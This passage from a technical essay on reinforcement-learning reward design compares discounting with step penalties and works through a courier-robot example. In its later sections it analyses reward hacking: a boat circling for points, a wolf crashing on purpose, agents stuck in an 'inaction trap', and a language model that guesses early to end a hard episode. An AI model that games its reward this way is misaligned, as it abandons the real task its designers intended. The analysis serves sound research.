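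| Right first | 5, 6, 7, 18 | 18 | 36 |

An undiscounted penalty that runs until the last delivery makes the courier go left first, because that trip is shorter. A discounting agent with γ = 0.99 goes right first, because that gives a return of 3.66, compared with 3.57 for going left first. *Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains how the preferred route depends on γ. As γ approaches 1, maximising the discounted return becomes equivalent to minimising the sum of the arrival times. A detour early in the trip delays every later delivery, so it adds to that sum once for each of them. When γ is close to 0, the agent cares mainly about reaching the first reward quickly, so in this example it goes left first again, to the nearest house.

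The designer can make the penalty depend on when each parcel arrives, as the discounted reward does, by charging 1 per step for each undelivered parcel. The undiscounted total is then the sum of the arrival times. If the designer also discounts the charges, the identity applies to each parcel separately.

### Turning down the job

So far the agent has had to take one of the routes. Suppose it can also stay at the depot without penalty. A job with bonus B and length T is worth B − cT, so the agent declines any job whose bonus is below cT. With c = 0.05, it accepts a bonus of 1 for a 10-step trip and refuses it for a 30-step trip. In the courier example, leaving through the exit takes one step and incurs a penalty of c, so the robot leaves instead of making the 10-step delivery only if B is below 9c. This threshold is lower if the designer also penalizes abandoning the parcel.

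A discounting agent will always take a positive reward over nothing, however late the reward arrives. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 after 500 steps is worth about 10⁻²³, which is still more than zero. The agent will therefore send the robot across the city for a parcel worth less than the electricity the trip uses. It will turn down a job only if taking it would delay or replace something better.

A minimum-time task gives no bonus for reaching the goal, so an agent that could stop without penalty would never start. In the usual form of the task, the only alternative to reaching the goal is to keep taking steps forever, which makes the total penalty infinite without discounting. ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* describes the usual formal treatment, which keeps the total finite by considering only policies that eventually reach the goal. With discounting, the total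 penalty for never reaching the goal is only 1/(1−γ), but this is still larger than the penalty for reaching it in any number of steps T, which is (1 − γ^T)/(1−γ). This comparison assumes that every step has the same penalty.

### When the discounted agent never sets out

The line of six squares from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* breaks that assumption. The squares have the numbers 0 to 5, the goal is square 5, and a step in either direction from any other square costs that square's number plus one. For an agent on square 0, the discounted costs are

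- staying: 1/(1−γ)
- going: 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

The two costs are equal at a γ of about 0.916, so the agent loops at the start forever at γ = 0.9 but sets out at γ = 0.95.

Under the same reward function, whether the agent completes the task also depends on where it starts. At γ = 0.9, the penalty from square 1 is 11 for turning back and 11.6 for going on, so the agent turns back. From square 2, the penalty is 12.9 for turning back and 10.65 for going on, so it finishes the trip.

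Georgiev and his co-authors prove that in any task where an agent can reach the goal but can also go round in circles, some set of positive step costs and some discount factor make circling optimal. The theorem does not establish how often this happens with costs that a designer would choose.

They propose dropping the discount and using *truecost*, their term for costs measured in real quantities such as time, energy, distance or money. Engineers then do not have to adjust invented rewards until the robot behaves as intended. The costs stop at the goal, so the total stays finite and the usual mathematical reason for discounting disappears. They accept that discounting may suit unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but say that in robotics it is a dangerous departure from the real costs. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for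 Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, had already found a similar advantage in tasks with traps such as staircases. In these tasks, an undiscounted step penalty guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal if any plan can. Discounted step penalties and discounted goal rewards do not provide this guarantee.

Minimizing average cost per step also avoids discounting, but it still leaves the designer with a number to tune. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, a robot receives a bonus and returns to the start each time it reaches the goal. Suppose that its cheapest route costs 12 and takes 12 steps, a rougher route costs 15 and takes 5 steps, and waiting in a corner costs 0.1 per step. If the bonus is below 10.8, waiting has the lowest average cost. If the bonus is above about 17.1, the robot takes the rougher route because it can collect bonuses more often.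 Only a bonus between those values makes the robot choose the route that is cheapest for a single trip.

The obvious reply to the six squares is to set γ nearer to 1, and for a plain goal reward, a theorem supports it. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers tasks of limited length in which a checker marks the final result right or wrong, and proves that every Blackwell optimal policy is a shortest-path policy. If the agent has finitely many policies, a Blackwell optimal policy exists, and for any γ above some threshold, every policy optimal for that γ is also Blackwell optimal.

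When step costs are unequal, a simple bound gives a safe γ. If every step costs at least m, never reaching the goal costs at least m/(1−γ). If some route to the goal has an undiscounted total cost of C, its discounted cost is at most C. The best policy therefore reaches the goal whenever γ is above 1 − m/C. For the six squares, this bound is 14/15, or about 0.933, which is slightly higher than necessary.

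Georgiev and his co-authors are not persuaded by this reply, since the designer is still relying on a heuristic and hoping that γ is high enough. The bound partly addresses their objection, but it requires a rough idea, before training starts, of the total penalty for a successful trip. On long tasks, it also requires γ to be very close to 1. If the smallest step penalty is 1 and the best known route has a total penalty of 1,500, γ has to be above 0.9993, and the algorithm in *Reward Tweaking* was already failing above 0.99.

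## Comparing the two when duration or success is uncertain

The courier's uneven route takes 2 or 20 steps, depending on the gate. It averages 11 steps, one more than the steady route. With an undiscounted penalty of c per step, the average return is B − 10c for the steady route and B − 11c for the uneven one, so the agent takes the steady route whatever B and c are.

A discounting agent may choose differently. At γ = 0.9, the steady route is worth 0.349 of the goal bonus and the uneven route 0.466, so the agent takes the uneven route. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.904 and 0.899, so it takes the steady route. Its preference switches at a γ of about 0.975.

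### Why a discounting agent gambles on time

At γ = 0.9, arriving after 2 steps instead of 10 gains 0.461 of the bonus, while arriving after 20 instead of 10 loses only 0.227. The curve γ^T drops steeply at first and then flattens out, so early arrivals gain more than late ones lose. For any curve with this shape, the average value over several possible durations is higher than the value of the average duration (Jensen's inequality). A discounting agent therefore always prefers an uncertain arrival time to a certain one with the same average. The uneven route is one step longer on average, but its variability outweighs the extra step when γ is below 0.975.

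This preference is less strange if γ is read as the probability of surviving each step. If every step carries a 10% risk of losing the parcel, the robot gets through 2 steps with probability 0.81, 10 steps with probability 0.35 and 20 steps with probability 0.12. The gate gives an even chance of 2 or 20 steps, so the parcel survives with probability of about 0.47, compared with 0.35 on the steady 10-step route. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) proves that, when the risk per step is constant, a reward that comes either one step early or one step late with equal probability is likewise preferred to one that comes on time.

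A discounting agent prefers to gamble only on when rewards arrive. If all the parcels would arrive on the same step, it values an even chance of two parcels or none the same as one parcel for certain.

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, a curve that converts an amount of money or time into how much it matters. An agent that maximises average utility is risk-seeking if the curve is convex, like γ^T, and risk-neutral if it is a straight line, like −cT. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) studies agents whose sensitivity to risk stays constant, which requires either a straight line or an exponential curve. If each step costs 1, γ^T is an exponential function of the total cost, so an agent with a discounted goal bonus behaves exactly like a risk-seeking agent that counts every step in full.

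Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, applied this theory to robots with a goal to reach. (Their risk parameter for such an agent is 1/γ, which is above 1.) They describe a case where a designer should want a risk-seeking agent. A robot in a competition has to find the coffee pot before its rivals do, but it is probably no faster than they are, and second place is worth no more than last. A plan with an unpredictable finishing time gives this robot a better chance of winning.

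They also explain that the exponential curve is convenient because, with most other curves, the best action depends on how much cost the agent has already incurred. Suppose utility is minus the square root of the total cost, and the agent must choose between a certain further cost of 0.48 and an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. If it has already incurred 0.10, it gambles, but if it has already incurred 1.00, it takes the certain 0.48. Only straight lines and exponentials avoid this dependence, so a robot with a constant γ or a constant c can choose its route without knowing how long it has been out.

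### How many steps the variance is worth

We can compare an uncertain duration T with a certain one by finding the certain duration T\* that the agent would rate as equally good. For a discounting agent, γ^(T\*) must equal the average of γ^T. When γ is close to 1, T\* has a simple approximation.

Write a for −ln γ, so that γ^T = e^(−aT), and let m be the mean of T and v its variance. If aT is small, then

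e^(−aT) ≈ 1 − aT + a²T²/2

The average of T² is m² + v, so the average of the whole expression is

1 − am + a²(m² + v)/2

Taking the logarithm, with ln(1+x) ≈ x − x²/2, and dropping all powers of a above the second leaves −am + a²v/2. Since this must equal −aT\*, dividing by −a gives

T\* ≈ m − (a/2)v

The agent therefore subtracts (−ln γ)/2 times the variance of the duration from its mean. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives the general version for any total reward and notes that it holds for small values of the risk parameter.

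The uneven route has a mean of 11 and a variance of 81, because both outcomes are 9 steps from the mean. The agent should choose it when (a/2) × 81 is more than 1, which puts the switch at γ = 0.976, very close to the true value.

| γ | Certain duration worth the same as the uneven route | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.6 steps | 10.6 steps |
| 0.975 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
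| 0.5 | 3.0 | −17.1 |

The approximation fails when the durations are spread over more than a small part of the effective horizon. At γ = 0.5, it gives a negative number of steps, while the true figure is 3. Almost all of the value comes from the even chance of arriving in 2 steps. That chance is worth half as much as a certain arrival in 2 steps, and so is a certain arrival in 3 steps, because each extra step halves the value at γ = 0.5.

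The variance also doesn't capture which way the distribution is skewed. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) compares two gambles on when $1,000 will arrive. The first pays at once with probability 99% and after 100 days otherwise. The second pays at once with probability 1% and after 100 days otherwise. Both delays have a variance of 99, so at γ = 0.99 per day the approximation makes each gamble equivalent to a fixed delay half a day shorter than its mean delay. The exact reductions are 0.37 days for the first and 0.71 for the second.

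People do not treat the two gambles alike either. Mu and colleagues think it reasonable to choose a certain wait of 1 day over the first gamble, because the gamble carries a small risk of a very long delay, but to choose the second gamble over a certain wait of 99 days. A discounting agent accepts both gambles. In an experiment they cite, with five choices of this kind, only 2.9% of people gambled every time and 12.4% never did.

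### Making an agent prefer a predictable time

Many designers instead want an agent that avoids uncertain delays. Someone waiting for a delivery may prefer a reliable ten minutes to a trip that could take two or twenty. Mu and colleagues show that an agent can be impatient, consistent over time and averse to uncertain delays. One such agent values a bonus at B divided by the average of γ^(−T). At γ = 0.9, the uneven route is as bad for this agent as a route that always takes 14.75 steps, so the courier stays on the pavement.

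A designer can produce this behaviour with ordinary rewards by multiplying the step penalty by 1/γ at each step. At γ = 0.9, the penalty rises by 11% a step. If it starts at 0.11, the total is 1.87 for the steady route and averages 3.73 for the uneven one. However, the average total can become infinite. A robot with a 5% chance of finding the exit at each step needs only 20 steps on average, but its average total penalty is infinite because the penalty grows faster than the chance of still being inside shrinks.

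Other recent work also uses the exponential of total cost. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) compares two ways of measuring how closely two states are connected. The older one, the successor representation, adds up the probabilities of all paths between them, each multiplied by γ once per step. The newer one, the default representation, multiplies each probability by e^(r/λ) instead, where r is the total reward along the path and λ is a positive constant. If every step has a reward of −1, this factor is γ^T with γ = e^(−1/λ), where T is the number of steps. In the paper's test mazes, most squares have a reward of −1 and some red squares −20, so crossing a red square counts as much as 20 ordinary steps in the default representation but only one in the successor representation.

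### When the courier can fall

For a discounting agent, a failed delivery and an infinitely late one are both worth 0, so the agent can never lose more than the discounted bonus it would otherwise have earned.

The shortcut takes 3 steps and succeeds with probability 0.8, so its expected discounted return is 0.8γ³. This is higher than the steady route's γ¹⁰ when γ⁷ is below 0.8, or γ is below about 0.969.

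| γ | Steady | Uneven | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | **0.125** | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.466 | **0.583** |
| 0.97 | 0.737 | **0.742** | 0.730 |
| 0.99 | **0.904** | 0.899 | 0.776 |

As γ rises, the best choice changes from the uneven route to the shortcut at about 0.625, back to the uneven route at about 0.967, and then to the steady route at about 0.975.

With an undiscounted penalty, the shortcut has a return of 0.8B − 3c, which beats the steady route when 7c > 0.2B, or c/B > 1/35. The penalised agent takes the steady route below that ratio and the shortcut above it, until c/B reaches 0.4 and leaving by the exit becomes better. It never takes the uneven route, so a designer who saw a robot waiting at a shut gate could infer that it was probably trained with a discount.

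In general, suppose a safe course always succeeds in T steps. A faster one takes k steps fewer but fails with probability f, and a failed attempt lasts as long as a successful one. A discounting agent prefers the faster course if (1−f)γ^(T−k) is greater than γ^T. Dividing by γ^(T−k) gives

f < 1 − γ^k

A penalised agent prefers the faster course if (1−f)B − c(T−k) is greater than B − cT, which gives

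f < ck/B

These limits are the *indifference points* of the two reward functions. Designers can also use them to test a reward before training. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01B, the indifference points are close for small time savings and far apart for large ones.

| Steps saved | Accepted chance of failure, discounting | Accepted chance of failure, step penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
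| 50 | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |

To save more than 100 steps, the penalised agent would accept certain failure. The discounting agent always requires some chance of success.

The limits also differ when the slower course is unreliable. Suppose it succeeds half the time and the faster one saves 10 steps. The discounting agent accepts a success probability as low as 45.2% for the faster course, because it compares the two probabilities as a ratio. The penalised agent subtracts them, so it accepts anything down to 40%. On hard tasks, where even the best policy often fails, a penalised agent with the same c therefore gives up a larger share of its successes.

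All this assumes that a fall ends the episode. If the robot lies on the stairs while the penalty keeps accumulating, the undiscounted agent avoids the shortcut whatever the value of c, as in Koenig and Liu's tasks with staircases. Tarbouriech, Zhou and colleagues assume in *Stochastic Shortest Path* that, for this kind of task, some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. If all the courier's routes included stairs, every policy would have an infinite total penalty on average, and the step penalty could no longer rank them. The discounted bonus could still rank them, because a robot that never arrives earns 0.

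### Success first, then speed

Raising γ makes the discounting agent less willing to risk failure. The courier's steady route is Blackwell optimal, since it is best for every γ between about 0.975 and 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* explains what such policies have in common by expanding the return around γ = 1.

Let ε be 1−γ, p the success probability and L the average length of successful episodes. (The paper does not discount the first step, so its formula has L−1 where this one has L.) An episode that succeeds after T steps has a return of (1−ε)^T, which is about 1 − εT. Averaging over the successes and multiplying by p gives

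average return ≈ p(1 − εL) = p − εpL

The failures contribute nothing. If no episode lasts more than H steps, the error is at most H(H−1)ε²/2.

When γ is near 1, an agent choosing between two policies puts success first and uses the length of successful episodes only to break ties. If one policy succeeds more often, the difference in p stays the same as ε shrinks, while the difference in εpL shrinks to zero. For small enough ε, the agent therefore prefers the more reliable policy, however slow it is. If both succeed equally often, the p terms cancel and the agent prefers the policy with the smaller L. If L is also equal, the next term in the expansion favours the policy with the more variable duration. A courier trained with any γ below 1 would still prefer the gate to a route of exactly 11 steps.

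The paper concludes that, up to a point, accuracy and length do not trade off. This is true when some of the length is unnecessary. If every shorter policy is slightly less reliable, a Blackwell optimal agent doesn't get any faster, just as the courier stays on the steady route even though the stairs would save 7 steps.

The error bound suggests that γ should be close enough to 1 that ε is well below 1/H. With γ = 0.99 and at most 20 steps, the error is no more than 0.019. For an answer of up to 4,000 tokens, even γ = 0.9999 allows an error of 0.08. The paper proves a limit on 1−γ that guarantees Blackwell optimality, but it is far too strict to use in practice. For a task with ten states (counting the same situation at two different times as two states), one starting state, a reward of 1 and coin-toss probabilities, the limit is of the order of 10^(−274). For the paper's language-model experiments,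 the researchers found γ by trial.

For any finite set of tasks, some γ is close enough to 1 that the agent always prefers the policy most likely to succeed, but no single γ works for every possible task. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves this for discounted costs, and a goal bonus shows the same problem. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.999, a certain success after 1,000 steps is worth 0.37, so the agent would rather take a 40% chance of success on the next step.

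A designer may not always want to put success first. Freire and Delgado describe a person who has to cross a river above a waterfall. Walking further upstream before swimming makes drowning less likely, and there is a bridge 10,000 metres away. If success always comes first, the person walks all the way to the bridge, even when a much shorter walk would have made the swim almost safe. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, find it natural to put success first for climbers on Mount Everest, who would not trade their lives for a quicker ascent. They contrast the climbers with someone flying to a concert, who might risk a tight connection rather than hire a private jet, because missing the concert only wastes the ticket.

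As a compromise, Freire and Delgado propose adding a fixed bonus K for reaching the goal to a speed bonus between 0 and 1. If the alternative is certain success, the agent never accepts a success probability below K/(K+1), however much time it would save. This minimum is 50% with K = 1 and 80% with K = 4. However, the agent has to keep track of the time, because the sum of a constant and an exponential is not an exponential. The agent becomes more careful as the speed bonus shrinks.

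Freire and Delgado tested the idea on a grid 5 squares wide and 100 long, where crossing by the bridge takes 201 steps. With K = 1, the agent reached the goal more than 96% of the time at all three strengths of current. In the strongest current, though, it was less likely to succeed than agents with a plain discount or a fixed penalty for giving up, at the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to risk aversion. That seems to be a mistake, because their speed bonus, e^(−0.1C) for a total cost C, makes the agent risk-seeking about cost. It is the same curve as a discount of about 0.905 per step.

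### The incentive to fail fast

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* also remarks that a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting when a task's result is either right or wrong. It suggests that several length penalties for language models, if properly implemented, produce the same ordering, with accuracy first and length second.

Only the first half of this is true of a plain step penalty. Let F be the average length of failed episodes. The penalised agent pays for every step of every episode, so its average return is

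pB − c(pL + (1−p)F)

If c is small enough, the penalised agent still prefers the more reliable policy. But between equally reliable policies, the discounting agent minimises L, while the penalised agent minimises the average length of all episodes, including failures. The penalised agent can therefore gain by failing sooner, for example when choosing between two policies that each succeed 80% of the time.

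| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps when it succeeds | 10 | 12 |
| Steps when it fails | 50 | 5 |
| Average steps over all episodes | 18 | 10.6 |
| Discounted return (bonus 1, γ = 0.99) | **0.724** | 0.709 |
| Penalised return (bonus 1, c = 0.01) | 0.620 | **0.694** |

The discounting agent chooses A for every γ between 0 and 1, and the penalised agent chooses B for every positive c, so a smaller penalty does not remove the disagreement. The two agents agree if success is certain, or if failures take equally long under both policies.

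The same incentive applies partway through an episode. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success and needs 20 more steps to find out. With a bonus of 1 and c = 0.01, continuing adds 0.1 to the average return and subtracts 0.2 in penalties, so the penalised agent gives up if it can end the episode immediately. The discounting agent continues because even a small chance of a late bonus has positive value. A language model may end the episode by writing down a guess as soon as a problem looks hard.

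A designer who wants a step penalty without this incentive can apply it only when the episode succeeds. The average return is then p(B − cL), which matches the expansion of the discounted return when c = εB. The bonus must be larger than the total penalty for the longest successful episode, or a slow success will have a lower return than a failure. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, this happens to successes that take more than 100 steps.

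Sometimes, though, the owner does want failed attempts to end quickly. If the courier can keep trying until the parcel arrives, policy A needs an average of 22.5 steps per delivery (18/0.8), while policy B needs only 13.25. When failed attempts use the same electricity or computing time as successful ones, a penalty on every step matches the owner's costs better than a discount does.

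## Setting the penalty and pricing every way an episode can end

A slow delivery uses electricity and delays the courier's next one. The reward lost to that delay is the *opportunity cost* of the trip. The step penalty c should cover both the electricity and the opportunity cost, and on a busy day the opportunity cost can be the larger part.

### What a step could otherwise earn

Suppose parcels are always waiting at the depot, each delivery earns a bonus of 1, and the robot can start a new trip as soon as it finishes the previous one. Repairs after a fall on the stairs take 50 steps. Over many trips, the reward per step is the average reward of a trip divided by its average length.

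| Option | Average reward per trip | Average steps, with repairs | Reward per step | Return per trip at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady route | 1 | 10 | **0.100** | **0** |
| Uneven route | 1 | 11 | 0.091 | −0.1 |
| Risky shortcut | 0.8 | 13 | 0.062 | −0.5 |
| Exit | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The steady route earns the most reward per step, 0.1. Each extra step on a trip therefore reduces the owner's reward from later trips by 0.1, so 0.1 is the right value for c.

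The theory of average reward leads to the same price. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the criterion to Howard's work of 1960. Let g be the highest average reward per step that any policy achieves. The *differential value* h(s) of a state s is the reward the agent collects from there on, minus g for every step. Under the best policy, averaging over chance,

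h(s) = R − g + h(s′)

where R is the next reward and s′ the next state. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give an example with three states, A, B and C, which the agent visits in a fixed cycle. It earns 3 on leaving A and nothing otherwise, so g is 1. The differential values of A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0. For A, the equation reads 3 − 1 + (−1) = 1.

If we follow the equation through a whole trip, from the depot back to the depot, h(depot) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the trip's total reward minus g times its length. This is zero for the best route and negative for any route that earns less per step, as in the last column of the table. An agent that learns from single trips with a step penalty of g therefore chooses the same route as an agent that maximises reward per step over all its trips.

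The designer doesn't know g in advance, because it depends on the best policy, but can start with a rough guess and correct it. At c = 0 the steady and uneven routes tie. If the robot happens to take the uneven one, the designer measures 0.091 per step and sets c to that. The steady route now scores higher and earns 0.1 per step, so the designer raises c to 0.1, after which neither the route nor c changes. Naik and colleagues' agent keeps a running estimate of its average reward, which it moves slightly towards each new reward. They subtract this estimate from the rewards to speed up learning, and in their never-ending tasks the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best. The subtraction matters for the courier because the designer has cut the work into separate trips, so the agent's return no longer includes the later trips that a delay holds up.

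This value of c is right only if time is scarce. A robot with one parcel a day misses no other deliveries by arriving a few steps later, so c should account for only the electricity and the customer's impatience. A one-time delay also doesn't change the long-run average reward. A robot that idles for its first 1,000 steps has the same average as one that starts work immediately, and the delay shows up only in the differential values.

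Yael Niv and colleagues proposed in 2007 that animals set their pace using the same kind of time penalty. In such models, reviewed in *Tamping Ramping*, the animal chooses both an action and a latency τ, the time it spends on the action, to maximise average reward. If g is the average reward per second, spending τ seconds forgoes gτ of reward, which *Safety out of control* calls an "opportunity cost for sloth", while hurrying takes effort. If the effort penalty is k/τ, the total k/τ + gτ is lowest at τ = √(k/g), so an animal should act twice as fast when the average reward quadruples. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* gives a stronger relation, in which the best latency is inversely proportional to the average reward, but the exact curve depends on how effort rises with speed. A designer could use the same formula to choose how hard to drive a robot's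 motors.

### Repeated work rewards speed without a penalty

The robot in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that returns to the start after every bonus can learn to hurry even if nobody charges for time. Suppose one path takes 10 steps and uses 8 units of energy, while another takes 6 steps and uses 9. On a single trip the 10-step path is better, because it saves a unit of energy. If the trips repeat forever with a bonus of B, the two paths earn (B − 8)/10 and (B − 9)/6 per step. The quicker path wins if

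10(B − 9) > 6(B − 8)

which means that B is above 10.5. At exactly 10.5, both paths earn 0.25 per step, so the 4 steps saved are worth 1, the same as the extra energy.

A step penalty has no effect here, because it lowers both rates by c. A designer who finds the robot too hasty has to reduce the bonus instead, but to no less than 8. Below that, waiting without a penalty becomes better than either path.

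Before choosing c, the designer should check whether the agent's return includes rewards earned after the reset. If it does, the bonus already gives the agent an incentive to finish quickly, and c doesn't add to that incentive.

### How an ending worth zero attracts or repels

An agent receives zero reward after its episode ends, so it gains by stopping if it would otherwise lose reward and loses by stopping if it would otherwise earn more. That zero affects the agent's choices even if the designer never considered it.

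Suppose the gate and the stairs are closed, so the courier can only take the steady route or the exit. It takes the exit when 9c exceeds B, which for a bonus of 1 means a c above 0.111. The opportunity cost of 0.1 is below this threshold, but overestimating it by 11% is enough to make the courier abandon its parcel. On a trip of 100 steps, the margin is only 1%.

A wolf in a computer game became a popular example of this. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* translates a Chinese news report that quotes one of the designers. The wolf received 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second that passed. During training the wolves got worse at catching sheep, because running into a rock lost fewer points than an unsuccessful chase. If a crash ends the game, a wolf facing a 30-second chase should crash unless its chance of a catch is above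 20%, because at 20% the chase's expected score is 10 × 0.2 − 3 = −1, the same as for crashing. Perez's *Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life* describes a student project that penalised Pac-Man for living too long. In the first test, Pac-Man headed straight for the ghosts.

These are anecdotes, but *RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. Its method penalises an agent for specified bad steps on the way to a goal. When the researchers kept the penalty and removed the reward for the outcome, success fell to zero in every training run. The agents avoided the penalty by doing nothing useful, which the paper calls the "inaction trap".

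Rewards along the way cause the opposite problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents that people train by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment. Without discounting, an agent that can walk in a circle and receive more reward than punishment on each lap can earn an unlimited total by never reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits".

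In one experiment, agents learned at different discount factors from models of the rewards that 19 people had given in the Mountain Car task. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, with the car still in the valley when time ran out. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. In a second experiment, 42 people each trained a robot on a grid, with a discount factor fixed beforehand. Success fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a loop with positive total reward.

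Lowering γ helps here because it reduces the value of endless circling. On the line of six squares, where the agent received penalties and no bonus, lowering γ instead stopped the agent from setting out. Knox and Stone suggest γ = 0 for human reward. This removes the incentive to circle, but the trainer then has to reward the right move in every state, not just reaching the goal.

The best-known case of circling comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. To make finishing worthwhile, a finishing bonus would have had to exceed all the points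 the boat could still collect by circling. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour. That is less reassuring given Knox and Stone's experiments, in which the feedback itself rewarded the circling.

### When a learned reward has the wrong sign

Zero-valued endings went unnoticed for longer in imitation learning, where an algorithm derives the reward from demonstrations instead of a person writing it. In the adversarial version, a neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from an expert. Two common formulas turn D into a reward. The first, −log(1−D), is never negative, so it encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while the second, log(D), is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end it.

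*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) named these effects as a source of bias and illustrated them with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the never-negative formula, the first move earns about 0.30, the last earns about 0.48, and stepping back from the second state to the first earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.77, while a path that steps back once before finishing returns 1.06 because it earns the first reward twice. The direct path has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

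Another experiment used a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave the same answer for every move. On Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot must keep from falling, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the constant positive reward was enough to make it stay upright. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

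A good result on one kind of task can therefore come from the sign of the reward alone. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a pair of tasks to expose this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for 10 steps or leave early, but each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. They tested three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert when steps were worth +1 and did worse than random when steps were worth −1. The third failed the +1 task and succeeded at the −1 task.

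A related problem occurred in an algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. All the clips were the same length, and every step in a task was worth the same, so the comparisons gave no information about whether to end the episode early. The agent was left with whatever reward its network started with, and some runs matched the expert while others did no better than chance. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a similar ambiguity, in which an undetermined constant in the learned reward can decide whether ending the episode is desirable. Adding endless steps of zero reward after each ending moved the constant in the right direction but did not fully correct it.

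### What to charge for a failed ending

With a discounted step penalty of c, a robot that never arrives pays a total of c/(1−γ). The repair is to charge this whole sum on the step where an attempt fails, in place of that step's usual penalty. An attempt that fails on step T then has a return of

−c(1 − γ^(T−1))/(1−γ) − γ^(T−1) × c/(1−γ) = −c/(1−γ)

The return from failing no longer depends on T, so the robot gains nothing by failing sooner. A success always has a higher return because its penalties stop. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, any failure has a return of −10, while the steady route has a return of −6.51 even without a goal bonus. The robot therefore no longer leaves by the exit.

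Kostrikov and colleagues use the same sum, but their algorithm learns a reward r for the state after the ending, which is separate from the last step's reward. They add γr/(1−γ) to the last step's reward. If both rewards are −1, the total is −1/(1−γ), as above. They found it more stable to let the agent learn the value of the ended state step by step than to use the formula. *LS-IQ* (2023) later corrected another imitation algorithm that had set this value to zero. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends comparing such algorithms only on tasks of fixed length, where the problem can't arise.

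The repaired penalty ranks policies exactly as a discounted goal bonus does, by the identity for certain durations, so it accepts the same risks. At γ = 0.9 the courier still takes the stairs. With c = 1 and no bonus, the penalty for a fall would have to exceed about 24.5 to keep it on the pavement. But if every failed ending carried that penalty, a robot that can no longer deliver its parcel would do better to wander forever, for a total penalty of 10, than to end the attempt. Raising γ is safer, because above about 0.969 the courier avoids the stairs with the ordinary penalty of c/(1−γ) for a fall.

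Without discounting, the penalties in an episode that never ends add up to infinity, so the designer must limit the number of penalties. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) trains an agent to decide when to run a computationally intensive simulation, with a penalty of 1 for each run and a budget of L runs. If an episode ends without reaching the target, the agent receives a final penalty equal to the number of unused runs plus 1. Every failure therefore has a return of −L−1, while the worst success has a return of −L.

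This guarantees that any success beats any failure, but an agent may still risk failure for a faster success. Suppose the courier has a limit of 20 steps and a penalty of 1 per step, with no bonus. The penalty for a fall is then 21. The shortcut's average penalty is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 21 = 6.6, less than the steady route's 10, so the courier takes the stairs. The penalty for a fall would have to exceed 38 to prevent this.

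The designer can calculate the failure penalty from the risk the owner will accept. If the owner would accept an extra failure probability of at most f to save k steps, a failure should return at least ck/f less than a success of the same length. For the stairs, this gap is 7/0.2 = 35 step penalties, and adding the attempt's 3 steps gives 38. An owner who would accept only one more failure per 100 attempts to save 10 steps needs a gap of 1,000 step penalties.

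Sometimes the designer can calculate the penalty from the real consequences. In the example with repairs, the workshop takes 50 steps, each worth 0.1, so the penalty for a breakdown should be 5. If the designer leaves it out because the episode is already over, the shortcut has a return of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and beats the steady route's return of 0. With the penalty included, the shortcut's return is −0.5.

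### Different endings need different prices

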